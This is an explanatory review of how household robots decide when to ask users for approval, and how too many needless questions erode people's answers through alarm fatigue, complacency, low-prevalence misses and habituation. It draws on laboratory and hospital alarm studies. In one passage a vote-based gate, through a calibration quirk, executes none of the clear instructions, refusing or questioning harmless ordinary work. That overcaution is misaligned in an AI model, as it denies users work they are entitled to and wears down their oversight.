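# Over-asking by household robots: alarm fatigue, reflexive approval and question budgets

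## How a household robot comes to ask, and why most of its questions prove needless

When a household robot meets something unfamiliar, it can stop and send a person a *query*, which is a question or a request for approval, before acting or continuing. *Over-asking* means querying so often about harmless situations that the quality of people's answers falls. People who get ten pointless questions a day may ignore them, approve them without thinking or turn them off, and then treat the rare question about a real danger the same way. The problem matters most for *unlisted hazards*, which are dangers that the designers neither listed nor trained the robot on. Designers can't build a specific warning for a danger they never thought of, but they can give the robot a general rule to ask when something looks wrong, which will also trigger questions about many harmless situations.

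In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that is told to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware before, and its ordinary collision check finds no problem because the arm's path never touches the pitcher, but the cord would damage the pitcher when the lamp moved. If the robot cannot see whether the cord runs through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another viewpoint or ask the user before it moves anything. If it still can't tell, they say it should make only movements that are safe either way, or postpone the job.

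As a thought experiment, suppose the robot asks about a lamp. One question is little trouble, and most people would be glad of it. But a home is full of cords, and nearly all of them aren't wrapped around anything that matters. A robot that cannot tell the difference from where it stands will ask about those too.

### From a score to a question

A household robot usually decides whether to ask in three steps. First, a planner, now often a language model, turns the user's request into a proposed action. The system then scores that action by how uncertain the planner is between alternatives, how far the scene is from anything in the training data, or how much harm might follow. Finally, the robot asks the user if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts.

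*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) describes a simple way for a robot to decide when to ask a question. A language model reads an instruction alongside a written map of an apartment and gives it three scores between 0 and 1, for ambiguity, objects missing from the map, and contradictions with the map. The system adds these scores with weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, respectively. The robot executes the instruction if the total is 0.30 or less, asks a question if it is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses if it is higher.

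If a robot is told to "go to the chair" in a flat with several chairs, even the highest possible ambiguity score adds only 0.30 to the total, so on the weighted sum alone it would pick a chair and go. Sobczak and colleagues therefore add a separate ceiling, so that an ambiguity score above 0.40 triggers a question whatever the total. Lowering that ceiling to 0.20 would make the same robot ask more questions, even though what it can perceive and work out would not change.

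This gate would let the robot pull the lamp without asking. "Move the lamp" is clear, the lamp exists, and nothing in the order contradicts the map, so all three scores would be near zero. Sobczak and colleagues designed their test for misunderstood instructions and say it does not cover physical danger. A robot can ask about the cord only if its score responds to something like the cord. For unlisted hazards, that generally means a broad measure of novelty or uncertainty, but new things appear in a home all day and most of them are harmless.

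*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the usual starting point for "ask when unsure" in language-model planners. The model writes four candidate next steps plus "an option not listed here" and gives each a probability. The system keeps the options that pass a threshold fitted on a few hundred labelled examples, and the robot asks whenever more than one remains. In a food-sorting test that deliberately hid some of the user's preferences, the robot asked at 58% of its steps.

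Designers choose the threshold. Some set it by hand or tune it on examples, while *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives it from how serious each kind of error is. Designers can also set a *question budget*, which either limits how many questions the robot may ask in a period or applies a penalty for each one.

A threshold can also make a robot question every clear instruction. One of the gates that Derner compared had a small language model classify the same instruction ten times and used the share of votes as its confidence. Because ten votes cannot establish certainty, the method reserved a little probability for answers that received no votes. In two of the six model set-ups, this reserve was just large enough to put even a unanimous "clear" below the threshold. The gate then executed none of the clear instructions in any test set, though nothing about them was dangerous or odd. For one of those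 two set-ups, the next smaller value on the grid of possible settings would have let the unanimous votes through.

### What people do with the questions

A query protects the pitcher only if the person who gets it looks at the cord and tells the robot to stop. *Answer reliability*, written r, is the probability that a person who is asked about a real hazard stops the action. If the robot asks about 90% of hazards, people stop 0.9 × r of them. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee of task success requires a person who answers faithfully, which amounts to assuming that r is 1 or close to it. Over-asking undermines that assumption because it leads people to ignore queries, approve them unread, or turn them off.

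If a user ignores the question about the lamp, the robot follows whatever default its designers chose. If the default is to wait, the lamp stays where it is and the pitcher stays upright, but half-finished jobs build up around the house. Waiting can also be dangerous. Tsai and colleagues point out that an abandoned task can leave the robot holding a load or a full container. If the default is to go ahead after a time-out, the robot treats silence as consent and the pitcher falls over.

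*Reflexive approval*, or rubber-stamping, means approving a query without examining it. The yes looks the same to the robot as a considered one, so the robot pulls the lamp. The log records that a person authorised the move, which makes this failure harder to spot than silence. Tsai and colleagues also warn that an earlier yes may no longer be valid if another job interrupts the robot and it returns to the lamp an hour later.

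Some designs make a second decision after the user answers. Derner tested this with a scripted user who replied to questions about dangerous instructions with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The CATWAY gate executed none of the instructions, but this barely tested the second decision, because the gate refused 849 of the 852 cases outright and asked about only three. More importantly, the household instructions in that test broke one of three written safety rules, so the second check could apply a written rule. When no rule covers a hazard, the user's yes will probably decide whether the robot acts.

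The user's bluntest response is to disable the queries, or to grant a standing permission that has the same effect. From then on the robot carries out its own best plan without asking, even if the novelty score for the lamp is high. Unlike ignoring a single query, this removes every later chance for a question to prevent harm, including in rooms and tasks the user was not thinking about when the questions became annoying.

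Hospital wards offer a close parallel. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a qualitative study of intensive-care nursing, nurses describe ignoring low-priority alarms, judging by habit and sometimes deliberately disabling an alarm.

A careless click can come from either of two quite different attitudes, alarm fatigue or automation complacency. *Alarm fatigue* is a slower, weaker or missing response to alarms after many that needed no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 publications and found that definitions vary. Most describe frequent alarms that gradually make people less responsive, with results that include late responses, distrust and switched-off alarms. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. The review *Complacency and bias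 in human use of automation* (2010) treats it as a problem of attention that arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

A fatigued user approves the robot's requests because they no longer believe the questions matter, while a complacent user approves them because they trust the robot too much. The same question can encourage both attitudes because it comes with a plan attached. When the user approves the plan and nothing breaks, the episode suggests both that the question was pointless and that the plan was sound. The two attitudes look the same in a log of clicks, but they may need different remedies. Asking fewer questions should help a fatigued user, but a complacent user could take the drop in questions as further proof that the robot knows what it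 is doing.

### Why a good detector still asks mostly for nothing

Two rates describe how well a robot chooses when to ask. *Sensitivity* is the share of hazardous situations in which the robot asks, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless situations in which it asks. The household experiences the *positive predictive value*, the share of queries that concern a real hazard, but never observes the other two rates directly. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, similarly assume that people who work with alarms gain from experience a more or less accurate sense of how often an alarm is true, but not of the technical rates behind it.

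The false-alarm rate is easy to misread. A rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of the queries are false. It means that 5% of harmless actions set off a query, and almost all actions are harmless. If p is the share of actions that are hazardous, the positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

and when p is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps everything else.

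In an illustrative example, with inputs not measured in homes, a robot performs 200 consequential actions a day, meaning actions that could break something, spill something or injure someone if they went wrong. One in 10,000 of these actions involves a serious unlisted hazard. The robot asks about 90% of the hazardous actions (its sensitivity) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Over 50 days it performs 10,000 actions, of which one is hazardous and 9,999 are harmless. It therefore asks 0.9 useful questions on average and 9,999 × 0.05, or about 500, needless ones, which is 10 needless questions a day. The positive predictive value, the share of questions that are useful, is 0.9 divided by 500.85, or about 1 in 556.

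Over a year, the household answers about 3,650 needless questions and six or seven that matter. It also faces an average of 0.7 hazards that the robot never asks about.

The robot is 18 times as likely to ask about a hazardous action as about a harmless one, so a question from it is decent evidence of danger. It raises the chance that the action is hazardous from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 556. Because hazards are so rare to begin with, that chance is still very small to someone getting the ninth question since breakfast. Better sensitivity would barely help, since a robot that asked about every hazard would raise the chance to only about 1 in 501.

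Designers of other warning systems have faced the same arithmetic for decades. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies it to cars. Even if a car's sensors have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of warnings will precede a true collision scenario, because collisions are rare.

The result moves a good deal when the inputs do. The table gives the household example with one or more of them changed.

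| Assumption | Useful queries in 50 days | Needless queries in 50 days | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example as above | 0.9 | 500 | 0.18% (about 1 in 556) |
| Hazard ten times commoner | 9 | 500 | 1.8% (about 1 in 57) |
| False-alarm rate ten times lower, same sensitivity | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% (about 1 in 57) |
| Both changes together | 9 | 50 | 15% (about 1 in 6.5) |
| Lower false-alarm rate bought with a higher threshold | 0.64 | 50 | 1.3% (about 1 in 80) |

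A more common hazard and a lower false-alarm rate improve the predictive value equally, but they lead to very different numbers of questions. With the more common hazard, the user still gets about ten questions a day, with a genuine one every five or six days. With the lower false-alarm rate, the user gets about one question a day, with a genuine one every eight weeks. Whether people tire because there are so many questions or because so few are genuine is an empirical question. For half of all questions to be genuine at the original hazard rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one needless question in some 11,000 harmless actions.

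The last row of the table shows why a designer cannot just raise the score at which the robot asks. Suppose the scores of harmless and hazardous actions follow bell curves of the same width. If a robot starts with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms tenfold lowers its sensitivity to about 64%, so it stays silent about more than a third of the hazards. To get the third row instead of the fifth, the robot has to become better at telling a snagged cord from a loose one, with better cameras, a second look or a better model of which objects pull on which.

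The guess of a 5% false-alarm rate looks optimistic for homes, if anything, judging by Derner's results. On 183 clear household instructions, every gate and prompt except the faulty vote-based one asked or refused instead of acting at once in 8% to 29% of cases. The range was 2% to 9% in two other settings, a production cell and an indoor delivery robot. The comparison is loose because the figures come from small language models that judged written text, with no robot in motion. Most of the clear household instructions were also paired with an ambiguous or dangerous counterpart, which probably makes them harder than an average request, and a single instruction may contain many actions.

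Derner suggests that operators could detect over-asking without labelled data by tracking how often the robot asks about an instruction that the user then confirms unchanged. This takes little effort but is so far untested beyond the experiments that prompted it. It also can't distinguish a needless question from a warning about a real hazard that the user approved without reading, since both end in a confirmation. If r has already collapsed, the tracker would count the missed warnings as evidence that the robot should ask less.

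Direct long-term evidence from homes is thin, but user studies do record how people feel about household robots' questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of robots that learn about people's belongings, participants felt less need to keep track of what the robot did not know when it asked questions than when they had to lead the teaching themselves (mean ratings of 2.72 and 4.67). They also rated the asking robot the most interruptive, with a mean score of 3.20, against 2.28 for a version that saved its questions until after the task. However, the questions were about personal objects, and ratings of burden do not show whether anyone would catch the one query in 556.

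The gap exists partly because useful queries are so rare. On the example's figures, ten households using such a robot for a month would produce about 60,000 consequential actions but only six unlisted hazards and five or six useful queries. That is far too few to estimate r, and no responsible researcher would let the accidents happen in order to count them. Evidence therefore has to come from other kinds of study. Laboratories can stage hundreds of alarms in an afternoon, but the lowest predictive value that Manzey and colleagues gave their participants was 0.1, more than fifty times the figure in the household example. Hospitals, homes with smoke alarms and users of software agents offer longer exposure to real warnings and requests, but they match a household robot less closely.

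## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, complacency and rare targets

A user might approve a dangerous action because of alarm fatigue or automation complacency, but other mechanisms can also contribute. Real hazards are so rare that even a careful user may fail to recognise one, and the robot's queries look so alike that the user's brain may process them less and less. Laboratory experiments can separate these mechanisms, each of which responds differently to a change in how often the robot asks.

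### Crying wolf

The psychologist Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the standard early work on false alarms, threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less. In a later version, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point before it came. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz wanted to distinguish the loss of fear from the loss of protective action, since one can occur without the other. Similarly, a robot's user could stop worrying about its questions well before they stopped reading them.

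Later researchers counted responses instead of measuring fear. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-and-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest responded to all of them or none. In the dissertation behind the paper, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses*, Bliss (1993) also reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

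Matching is an odd rule for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. In the household example, where one query in 556 concerns a real hazard, matching would make the answer reliability r equal to 1/556. With six or seven useful queries a year, the household would stop one accident about every 85 years. Nobody has tested matching at rates anywhere near that low, so this estimate assumes the rule still holds there.

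The experiments by Manzey and colleagues tested a lower rate of true alarms than most, down to 10%. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of containers passing a control point. The students could not inspect a container themselves, and had five seconds to send it for rework. If they did nothing, it went through, much as a robot might go ahead after a time-out. When 10% of alarms were true, the students responded to about 16% of them by the second block of trials. When 70% or 90% were true, they responded to nearly all.

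Many of the students did not match probabilities individually, although the averages look as if they did. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically every one. An average r can therefore mislead in a home with several people. An average of 0.5 might describe two residents who each catch half the hazards, or one who catches them all and one who approves every request.

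Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring the alarms was rational under their scoring, which gave two points for a correct decision and took two away for a wrong one. With real hazards, a missed danger and a false alarm are not equally bad. If a user could not examine the scene at all, stopping the robot at every query would be worthwhile once the average accident was more than 555 times as bad as a needless stop. A house fire is easily that much worse, but a chipped saucer is not. For workplaces where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airlines already require of pilots when the collision-avoidance system sounds, but a household has no one to issue or enforce such an order.

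People can become slower to respond to alarms before they start ignoring them. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured response times. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly reacted quickly when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but clearly shifted to slow reactions at 25%. Slow answers matter most when a robot is set to act if it gets no reply within a time limit.

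### When people can look for themselves

The user of a household robot can usually walk over to the lamp, or open the camera view, and see where the cord goes. Being able to check alarms greatly changed behaviour in the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues. In the second, 80 students could open an image of the container that always showed whether the alarm was true. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task. Even when 90% of alarms were false, none of the students ignored alarms altogether; they checked almost all of them, and 98% of their decisions about those alarms were correct.

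Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds barely reduced how often participants checked. Adding a third task brought the cry-wolf effect back. Sixty students had to replace coolant as well as order supplies and deal with alarms. Those with 10% true alarms ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. With 30% true alarms, checking remained the most common response. On this evidence, a user with a hand free and an easy way to look may well check before answering a robot's question, but one who is cooking, on a call and minding a toddler probably won't.

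This is the most encouraging result in the false-alarm literature, but it is hard to apply to household robots. With the detection settings Manzey and colleagues used, the group with 10% true alarms received a true one about every three minutes, while the household in the example receives one about every eight weeks. The students worked for two blocks of 13 minutes and could earn up to 15 euros on top of a basic payment for doing well. They had no way to mute the system or leave it running in another room. A short, paid session can show that people are able to keep checking, but not that they would still do so five months after buying a robot.

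Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would rather err by following a decision aid's prompt than by ignoring it. In the simulated plant, the aid prompted the cautious action, which was to rework the container. If a robot words its query as "Shall I move the lamp?", it prompts the user to say yes, and the same bias could then push people towards reflexive approval instead of caution.

### What false alarms do while the robot is silent

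The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of dependence on a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means taking no precautions while it is silent. In his account, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed dangers should reduce reliance. For a household robot, compliance would mean treating a query as a sign of possible danger, and reliance would mean leaving the robot unsupervised on the assumption that, if something were wrong, it would ask.

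*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no help with the gauge, and others had an automated voice that was always correct. The rest had a voice that was correct on 60% of trials and made either only false alarms or only misses. In 80 trials, the false-alarm-prone voice announced all 40 real failures and 32 that did not exist.

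People with this aid still reported 93% of the real failures, so the false alarms did not make them ignore true ones. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for people with the perfect aid, apparently because they double-checked the gauge. They also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no aid, even though their aid never missed a failure. The miss-prone aid harmed performance less. People responded to its alarms as quickly as to the perfect aid's, since it never gave a false one.

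The false alarms also hurt the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, which means people were watching the gauge when they could have left it alone. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people decide the system is unreliable and stop distinguishing between its types of error, so reliance falls along with compliance. The evidence is divided. According to the review by Manzey and colleagues, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler also found that the effects overlap, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. But in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, students whose alarms were mostly false trusted the green light completely.

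If false alarms do spread distrust, the user of a robot that over-asks might watch it closely even during jobs it does not ask about. This would be tiring and would defeat the purpose of owning the robot, but it would also be the only protection against hazards the robot never asks about.

### How bad an aid has to be before it does harm

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is correct less than about 70% of the time. This figure became a rule of thumb for designers, and the US Federal Aviation Administration later asked whether it could use such a rule for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reported a more formal analysis of 12 studies for the agency. It estimated the threshold at 65%, but with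 a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. It found no statistically reliable relationship between the benefit of an aid and its hit rate, false-alarm rate or positive predictive value.

The larger problem for a robot is that staying silent counts as correct whenever no question is needed, which is almost all the time when danger is rare. The robot in the household example makes the correct choice about asking in 95% of its actions, far above either threshold, yet 555 of every 556 questions it asks are needless. A robot that never asked anything would score 99.99%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with aircraft conflict software, which passed the threshold when they counted a large set of correct silences but fell below even the bottom of the confidence interval when they counted none. The threshold therefore gives almost no guidance on how many needless questions a household will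 tolerate.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide on a series of simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. This suggests that cutting a few of a robot's questions each week may have no measurable effect.

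### Complacency, or sensible neglect

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied trust in automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that dealt with engine malfunctions. For some, the system handled a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition noticed far fewer of the system's failures than people in the switching condition. Another group, whose only task was monitoring, detected failures very efficiently whether that share was constant or changing.

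A household robot performs steadily and its user is busy, which is similar to the conditions that produced complacency in the experiments. Those experiments predict that the user will scrutinize the robot's queries less and less. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. A more reliable robot is more helpful most of the time, but its user is less prepared when it makes a mistake.

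Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check the automation and then show that people check it less often.

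A rough version of that calculation for the household example assumes that a proper look at the scene takes ten seconds and always reveals a hazard. At one real hazard per 556 queries, the user spends about 93 minutes looking for each accident prevented. That is too long to spend saving a glass pitcher, but well worth it to prevent a fire. The user has to decide whether to look before knowing which kind of accident is at stake, and the robot can't tell them if the hazard is unlisted. A person who has seen several hundred harmless cords may reasonably judge that the next one is not worth ten seconds. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, that user might not be complacent, even if the pitcher then breaks.

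Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, raise a related worry about the term "over-reliance". The term implies that a visible outcome, such as an operator failing to react when a computer gives no alarm, has a single cause. Several mental processes can produce that outcome, and training people to trust the computer less may not address the one responsible. Telling a robot's owner to "stay alert" may likewise not help if the owner is allocating ten-second checks sensibly.

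People can also rely too little on a good aid. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking*, gave participants a simple detection task and a fairly accurate aid that reported how certain it was. Person and aid together did far worse than they could have. Their efficiency was close to that of the least efficient way of combining two opinions, and lower than that of pairs of people. This seems to conflict with the complacency results. One possible explanation is that McCarley's participants had a single task and could form their own opinion on every trial, while the people in the flight simulation had handed a task over to the automation. A robot's user could rely on it too little or too much, depending on whether they look at the scene before or after reading the robot's proposal.

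### Rare targets are hard to see

A user may also look properly and still answer wrongly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare, even though they are no harder to see, is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

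Signal detection theory explains much of it. When the user looks at the lamp, the scene gives some overall impression of danger. Harmless scenes produce a bell curve of impressions centred on 0, and hazardous scenes produce a curve of the same width centred on d′, which measures how well the person can tell the two apart. The person says stop when the impression passes a certain point, the *criterion*. The criterion that keeps the expected cost of errors lowest is

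$$\text{criterion} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless stop}}{\text{cost of approving a hazard}}\right)$$

where q is the probability that a query concerns a real hazard. As q falls, the criterion rises, and the person needs stronger evidence before saying stop.

A user with a d′ of 3 has good eyesight and judgment by laboratory standards. If half the queries concerned hazards and both errors were equally bad, this user would set the criterion midway between the curves and stop 93% of the hazards. If only one query in 556 concerned a hazard, the same user would stop 27%. At that rate, they would stop 82% if they regarded approving a hazard as 100 times worse than a needless stop. These calculations assume an ideal decision-maker and invented weights for the two errors, but they show that r can fall sharply even when a user is alert, checks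 every query and reasons correctly from experience.

A shift in criterion is measurably different from tiredness. Tiredness makes people worse at telling hazardous scenes from harmless ones, so d′ falls and they tend to make more needless stops as well as miss more hazards. When the criterion shifts, they miss more hazards but make fewer needless stops. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found mainly this second pattern in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. A night's sleep should help a tired user but not one whose criterion has shifted, because the next day's queries would be just as unlikely to matter.

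Some of the misses in the original experiment may have come from pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared. People had got into the rhythm of pressing "absent" and noticed the mistake a moment later. Wolfe and colleagues then used harder pictures and found that many misses remained even when people could correct them. Both kinds of error seem likely when people answer a robot's questions. A user who taps yes and sees the cord a second later can still shout to stop the robot if its arm moves slowly.

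The effect also occurs in trained experts doing their normal work, whereas much of the other evidence here comes from students or short sessions. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to radiologists' ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. Household robot users face a different task, because they have to recognise a hazard that nobody has described to them, while radiologists search for a known kind of target.

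### The same box again

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. It doesn't depend on whether a person believes the stimulus is worth attention. Anderson, Vance and colleagues studied it with computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), they showed people repeated warnings in a brain scanner and saw a large drop in activity in visual areas by the second exposure. If people respond to a robot's queries in the same way, their attention might suffer within the first week, rather than only after months of ten queries a day.

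A single session can't show whether attention recovers afterwards, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings fell over the week but partly recovered from one day to the next. In a three-week field experiment that followed, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially, but much less among people whose warnings changed in appearance, a remedy discussed later.

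The field experiment was closer to a robot's query than the simulated plant was, because people were using their own devices, the warning asked them to approve something, and approving it was usually harmless. But it lasted only three weeks, and the consequences of granting an unwise permission on a phone aren't visible and immediate like those of a pitcher falling on the floor. One real accident might make people pay attention again, which a privacy warning doesn't do.

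Habituation to one kind of message can also carry over to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who had repeatedly dismissed ordinary notifications were also more likely to disregard a security warning they had never seen before. If this holds for robots, users could become less attentive to a question about a hazard after dismissing other messages that look like it. Suppose a robot asks which mug the user prefers, whether to start the dishwasher and whether to move a lamp, all in the same box with the same two buttons. The first two questions could make the user less attentive to the third. Counting only safety queries would then understate how many questions contribute to habituation.

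### Fewer questions, or a better mix

The cry-wolf effect and the low-prevalence effect depend on the proportion of questions that are genuine, while habituation depends mostly on how many questions there are and how far apart they come. The table compares two changes to the robot in the household example, which currently asks ten questions a day. The first drops half of its questions at random, as a crude question budget might. The second drops half of the needless questions and keeps every useful one, which would take better perception. The entries are inferences from the experiments above, since no one has run this comparison with a robot.

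| Mechanism | Half of all queries dropped at random | Half of the needless queries dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cry wolf and probability matching | r stays about the same, because the share of true alarms is the same | r rises, from a very low base |
| Complacency | r may fall, if fewer questions make the robot seem more capable | r may fall, for the same reason |
| Low prevalence | r stays the same | r rises from 27% to 35% for the ideal user with equal costs |
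| Habituation | r rises, with fewer exposures and longer gaps | r rises, for the same reason |

The random cut also halves the robot's sensitivity, from 90% to 45% of hazards, so r would have to double to keep the household as safe as before. Habituation is the only mechanism in the table through which this cut could raise r, and the longitudinal studies give no reason to expect that going from ten questions a day to five would double it. Dropping only needless questions is clearly better, but the low-prevalence calculation still gives a small gain, because real hazards would remain very rare, at one in 279 queries.

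The complacency entries are the least certain. In the experiments, people became complacent when the automation's reliability stayed constant and they were busy with other tasks. None of the experiments varied how often a machine asked for approval. People might trust a robot too much if it rarely asks questions, but they might also pay attention to a weekly question because it is unusual. Finding out which happens would take weeks of ordinary use, with people who were free to ignore the robot or turn its questions off.

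## What hospitals have recorded about alarm fatigue

Nurses work for years with alarms they can ignore, silence or switch off. On some wards, alarms that require action are almost as rare as useful queries in the household example. But hospital researchers seldom control how many alarms a nurse hears, so it is hard to tell why a response was slow.

### What counts as a false alarm

A bedside monitor collects signals from electrodes on the patient's chest, a sensor that measures blood oxygen and sometimes a pressure line in an artery. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, sort its alarms into three groups. Parameter alarms go off when a measurement such as heart rate stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Arrhythmia alarms go off when software detects a change in the heart's rhythm. Technical alarms go off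 when a problem such as a loose electrode disrupts the signal. Some alarms only display a text message on the screen. The most critical ones sound until someone silences them, and a patient can trigger one by brushing their teeth.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, called an alarm *valid* if it correctly identified the patient's state. A valid alarm was also *actionable* if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. All other alarms were *non-actionable*, including correct reports of harmless changes. The researchers avoided the words "true" and "false" because their meanings vary from study to study. Among seriously ill children in intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. On a general ward, the figures were 38.9%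 and 1.0%.

A robot's query can also be valid but non-actionable, as when the lamp's cord does run through a handle, but the handle belongs to an empty plastic jug. The positive predictive value in the household example counts only real hazards, so it corresponds to the share of queries that are actionable.

In Drew and colleagues' data, far fewer alarms were actionable than were true. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 86.8% of them were false. Of the 502 true alarms, 334 came from a single patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, so by that standard about one alarm in 322 was actionable.

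*Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* reports that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are thought to be clinically insignificant or to need no intervention. People often quote this range as the share of alarms that are false, but many of those alarms are accurate. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine and colleagues, 2016) puts the non-actionable share at 74% to 99%. One study in the review falls below that range, having found that 36% of alarms on an adult ward were actionable and 64% were not.

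### How many alarms, and how fast staff confirm them

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units (77 beds) for 31 days, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms against the stored signals and judged 88.8% of them false.

One patient set off 45% of the alarms that researchers checked. This patient's heartbeat produced a weak signal in most electrode readings, although one reading was strong enough for software to use. Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm that kept triggering alarms, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 when the alarm limit was 130. That patient's monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, and the nurse did not change the settings. A home might have the same problem if one awkwardly placed lamp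 accounted for half the robot's questions. A small fix for that lamp could then prevent more questions than a general change to the robot's threshold for asking.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months and also measured how quickly staff confirmed them. Nurses faced 10 to 18 alarms each per hour, and 85% of all alarms were technical. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, after a median of 11 seconds. For low-severity alarms, such as those for a moderately fast heart rate, the median was 132 seconds, and a quarter went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes.

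Staff took longer to confirm alarms when alarms were more frequent. For high-severity alarms, the median time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For low-severity alarms, it rose by one second for every 4.8 extra. At those rates, a hundred extra alarms an hour would add about 0.8 seconds (7%) to the high-severity median and 21 seconds (16%) to the low-severity median. The percentages differ less than the seconds because staff already took longer to confirm low-severity alarms. The high-severity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 67 to 1,000 alarms per extra second.

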